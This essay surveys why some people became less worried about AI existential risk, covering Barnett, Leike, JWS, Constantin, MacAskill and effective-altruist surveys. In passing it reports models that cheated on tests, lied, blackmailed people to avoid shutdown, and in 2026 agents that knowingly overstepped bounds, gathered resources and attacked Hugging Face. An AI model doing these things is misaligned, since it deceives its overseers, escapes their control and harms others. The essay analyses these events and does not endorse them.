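The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said they wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things. The forum author's account is the closest match, but the forum author already put the risk at 5% or more, at least forty times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. The account is therefore weak evidence that the attack on Hugging Face would persuade someone who started that low.

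The reasons that persuaded Hinton and Bengio would probably have less effect on those sceptics, who already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 but doubted that extinction would soon follow. They also already knew the standard replies, so they couldn't be persuaded by learning them, as Gowers was.

His case does fit another of the study's findings, that people expect their peers to influence them most. Gowers had known for years that very intelligent people disagreed with him about AI, but he began to read seriously when a fellow Fields medallist asked for his help. The study's sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and none of the people in these accounts is known as one. If a superforecaster who had put the risk at 0.1% in 2023 explained why the events of 2026 had raised their estimate to 5%, the other sceptics would have more reason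 to reconsider than Hinton or Hubinger could give them.

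## Reasons people give for becoming less concerned, or for changing priorities

In 2023, while Hinton and Bengio were growing more worried, JWS, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, moved towards the superforecasters' low estimates. Two years later the philosopher William MacAskill, who had co-written "The Case for Strong Longtermism", argued that improving the future deserves about as much effort as ensuring that humanity survives. His argument doesn't depend on the risk being low, so new evidence that AI is dangerous would count against JWS's change of mind much more than MacAskill's.

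### Machines that do what people mean

Older arguments about AI often assumed that developers would have to specify a goal exactly, and that a machine would then pursue it literally at any cost. If asked for paperclips, it would turn the planet into paperclips. Language models, however, take instructions in ordinary words and usually do what the person meant. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* points out that wording a request to a chatbot badly doesn't produce a ruthless paperclip-maker, and suggests that many very high estimates of doom came from the older assumptions. The essay maintains that there is still a case for AI risk, since current systems might have hidden goals, or people might lose control of them in some other way.

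Matthew Barnett, a frequent critic of AI risk arguments on the same forum as JWS, made the optimistic case more strongly. Barnett (2024), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, thought alignment would probably be "somewhat easy", largely because of GPT-4. After dozens of hours of testing, he judged it more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans, even in strange thought experiments that were almost certainly not in its training data. Defenders of the older arguments reply that they always expected AI to understand human values, and doubted only that it would care about them. Barnett answers that the models both understand what people intend and do it.

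Barnett argued that people could supervise more capable systems because judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it. In his view, people could train a system slightly cleverer than themselves, use it to train the next one, and so on. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that by this reasoning GPT-2 could have supervised GPT-4 through a chain of intermediate models. He recalled experiments in which such chains helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

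Events in July 2026 weakened the argument for being less concerned because of GPT-4's good character. OpenAI's agents often recognised that their actions were out of bounds and continued anyway, so thoughtful answers about ethics were a poor guide to behaviour on a hard task. The agents were also trying to pass their exercises by cheating, which is uncomfortably close to the old picture of a machine that pursues its goal too literally.

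It is less clear how far Barnett's own estimate had fallen. In 2023 he described a scenario in which people hand their work and then their power to AI systems whose values later drift. He thought this was somewhat likely and very bad. When critics suggested in 2025 that he had come to welcome this outcome, he said his views had changed less than they inferred. The scenario was still his best guess about how things could go wrong. But he distinguished AI systems seizing power from AI systems acquiring it legally and with people's consent, and he thought the second would probably be good or at least neutral. He gives AI systems about the same moral value as humans and, like Bostrom in 2026, takes into account the lives that faster medical progress could save. Much of the change is therefore in what Barnett would call a catastrophe, and a hacking incident can't show whether he is right about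 that.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that people can control AI systems much more easily than they can control one another, partly because developers can inspect and alter every number in a neural network. According to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a response by a much more pessimistic writer, they call their 1% estimate "a tail risk worth considering". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having the numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research into their meaning is slow. Later events have supported this reply, since the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and then Anthropic both turned from seeking a complete explanation of neural networks to more practical work. Without an earlier, higher estimate from Belrose or Pope, it is hard to count either as somebody who changed their mind.

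One LessWrong user, who had expected models to hide their real goals during training, described becoming less concerned after coming to think that human values were much simpler than they had believed. On this view, an honest program and a deceptive one might differ by only tens or hundreds of bits of information, which training could easily supply.

### A memo that didn't age well

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, became less worried about alignment over the course of 2025. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls being nervous early that year about models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about his concerns, but by January 2026 he thought it had aged badly, and he was more optimistic about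 alignment than he had ever been.

Leike's main evidence came from automated auditing. One AI agent puts a model in a tempting situation, such as running a shopping assistant for the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave, while another model judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. He considered whether the models were behaving well only because they recognised the tests. Anthropic had found and removed training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned.

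The summer's hacking incidents weakened this evidence, because Anthropic's tests hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), published in March, was more cautious than Leike. It argued that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes, a view that fits the summer's incidents fairly well.

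Leike wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models did, and he never claimed that superintelligence would be easy to align. He hoped to build a model that was as good as humans at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest of that research. The later experiment in which AI agents beat experienced researchers at fixing ten known faults supports part of this plan. But Anthropic had made little progress on tasks whose results are hard to check, despite working on them for much of 2025. One reader added that copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human scientists who work independently can catch one another's.

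Leike did not see his optimism as a reason to leave the field. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes both him and Greenblatt, who thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. If the risk depends that much on people's efforts, as Greenblatt thinks, becoming more hopeful about alignment is a good reason to keep working on it.

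### Politicians who paid attention

JWS moved from "deep uncertainty" about AI existential risk to thinking it low in absolute terms but high enough to be concerned about, while doubting that exact probabilities mean much here. The change had more to do with society than with the technology. JWS thought dangerous systems would probably cause visible trouble first, and that their developers would then withdraw them. The example JWS had in mind was Sydney, the erratic Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023. Politicians and voters had also grasped the problem faster than AI safety researchers expected. JWS concluded that AI no longer looked especially neglected, and was about as hard to influence as other global problems.

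Three of the worried forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave the same political reason for lowering their estimates. It was reasonable at the time, but anyone who relied on it should have become more worried again when policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. The alarm of autumn 2026 was a reason for renewed hope, though by late November it had produced no new laws.

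JWS was right that warnings would come before any catastrophe, and OpenAI did eventually deactivate the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. JWS also expected that making models bigger would run into serious problems, but that prediction has held up poorly, given how fast the time horizons METR measures have grown.

AI incidents can also make people more hopeful. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes becoming more hopeful because laboratories and officials reacted quickly to incidents, and because AI dangers now seem likely to emerge gradually instead of all at once. It still gives the hopeful outcome only a 30% chance, and says developers probably wouldn't catch a rogue superintelligence in time.

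*My AI vibes are shifting* presents competition as a reason for hope. If many companies share the revenue, governments can mediate between them, and each company will struggle to justify enormous spending on data centres. But Jacob Coxon complained that pressure to compete overwhelmed safety work at the leading laboratories, so more competition could also make companies more reckless.

### More impressed, but still not worried

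The blogger Sarah Constantin greatly raised her opinion of AI without becoming much more afraid of it. In April 2023 she published "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", based mainly on her doubt that machine learning would acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. About a year later, she withdrew that argument in *Rethinking AI*. She had assumed that nobody would spend large sums on robots trained with AI, but then Figure AI raised $675 million. She concluded that a large enough reward would eventually attract people able to solve problems that look too hard, expensive or weird, and that the industry would sooner or later build minds as intelligent as ours in every sense.

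But she still thought that the models of the time lacked the goal-seeking needed to reliably protect themselves or gather resources. She wasn't worried "on an emotional level", and she didn't know what to expect once AGI existed. Her doubt about the models' goals has proved only partly correct. OpenAI's agents were good at gathering resources, but self-preservation was apparently not their overriding aim.

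Constantin comes closest to having moved back, since she publicly withdrew a reassuring argument, but she did so long before the incidents. Barnett, JWS and Leike also wrote before July 2026, so we can't tell from their accounts whether the attack changed their minds.

### Making a good future better

MacAskill's argument concerns what is left to gain. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he uses numbers close to his own views: an 80% chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century, and a future that would then be only 10% as good as the best one people could feasibly achieve. He compares the value of completely solving each problem:

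- Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future.
- Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%.

The second gain is 36 times as large. Improving the future from 10% to 12.5% of its potential would be worth as much as eliminating the risk.

A higher estimate of the risk makes little difference. With only a 60% chance of survival, the second gain would still be 13.5 times the first, so the incidents of 2026 barely affect the argument about scale. The 10% estimate matters far more. MacAskill thinks that a world like ours without its obvious flaws could still be radically worse than the best feasible one. Someone who thought such a world was likely, and 90% as good as the best, would find survival more than twice as important as improvement.

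Scale alone also doesn't determine which problem to work on. If a year's work removed 36 times as large a share of the smaller problem as of the larger one, the two would be equally good choices. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two are "in the same ballpark of priority". He reposted the underlying model in April in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2026).

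Much of the work MacAskill recommends is still about AI, such as preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI systems good values as well as obedience, and deciding what rights digital beings should have. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) similarly placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top and listed gradual disempowerment and the moral status of digital minds as emerging problems. 80,000 Hours thought power grabs might need extra people even more than AI takeover does, because so few were working on them. Someone who followed this advice would switch from one AI problem to another, without necessarily thinking takeover any less likely.

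### Which way effective altruists have moved

Surveys of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, show little sign that large numbers are moving from AI to global health or animal welfare. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question had changed their main cause since joining. Of those who had changed, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future, a category that includes AI.

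These figures don't show that people who start with AI are especially loyal to it. Suppose 600 members of a movement start with global poverty and 100 with AI risk, and a fifth of each group leaves. Global poverty would lose 120 people and AI risk only 20, even though members of both groups were equally likely to leave.

Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that only AI risk and animal welfare gained priority since 2022. AI risk was a top priority for 35% of respondents, global health and poverty for 30%, and animal welfare for 21%. Agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The survey didn't follow the same people over time, so the gain for animal welfare could have come from people who had lost interest in AI, people who had left other causes, or newcomers.

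In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping the transition to AGI go well, and do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. In early 2026 it replaced the phrase "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade", because it had come to think 2030 to 2035 more likely than any earlier date. As with the AI Futures Project's later dates, the change concerned timing rather than danger, and 80,000 Hours kept its strategy.

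80,000 Hours went further that July. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager had seen AI improve faster than expected and no longer thought a plateau likely. The manager accepted that work in the other fields remains much more tractable, but thought AI's greater urgency and importance outweighed this. The board kept junior jobs in these fields, mainly because they teach skills that people could later use on AI. The manager also linked to other job boards in case the decision was wrong.

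### Why people may not announce that they worry less

People who stop worrying about AI have little reason to write about it. Coxon's resignation made news because he warned of disaster, whereas a researcher who decided the danger was exaggerated and moved to malaria control would probably not announce it publicly. People who leave effective altruism altogether are also unlikely to answer its surveys, so the surveys may miss many of those who changed their minds most.

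Others never had a definite estimate to lower. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why* acknowledges that an earlier figure came mostly from "vibes", and a figure like that can drift downwards for years without the person noticing.

Admitting the change can also be unpleasant. One blogger who had stopped being an "AI doomer" called the announcement a "coming-out post". Hundreds of people responded, though *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* describes their criticisms as mostly very good, and the blogger revised one part of the argument in response. Barnett faced harsher criticism, and one critic compared his reasoning to the justifications clever people find for doing evil. Someone whose salary and friends come from AI safety has more to lose than a blogger by admitting a change of mind.

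AI companies benefit when their researchers say that alignment is going well, so hopeful accounts from company staff may be easier to find than accounts from people who lost interest and left. Those studying why people change their minds could get a more accurate picture by questioning the same people every year, including those who have moved to other work.
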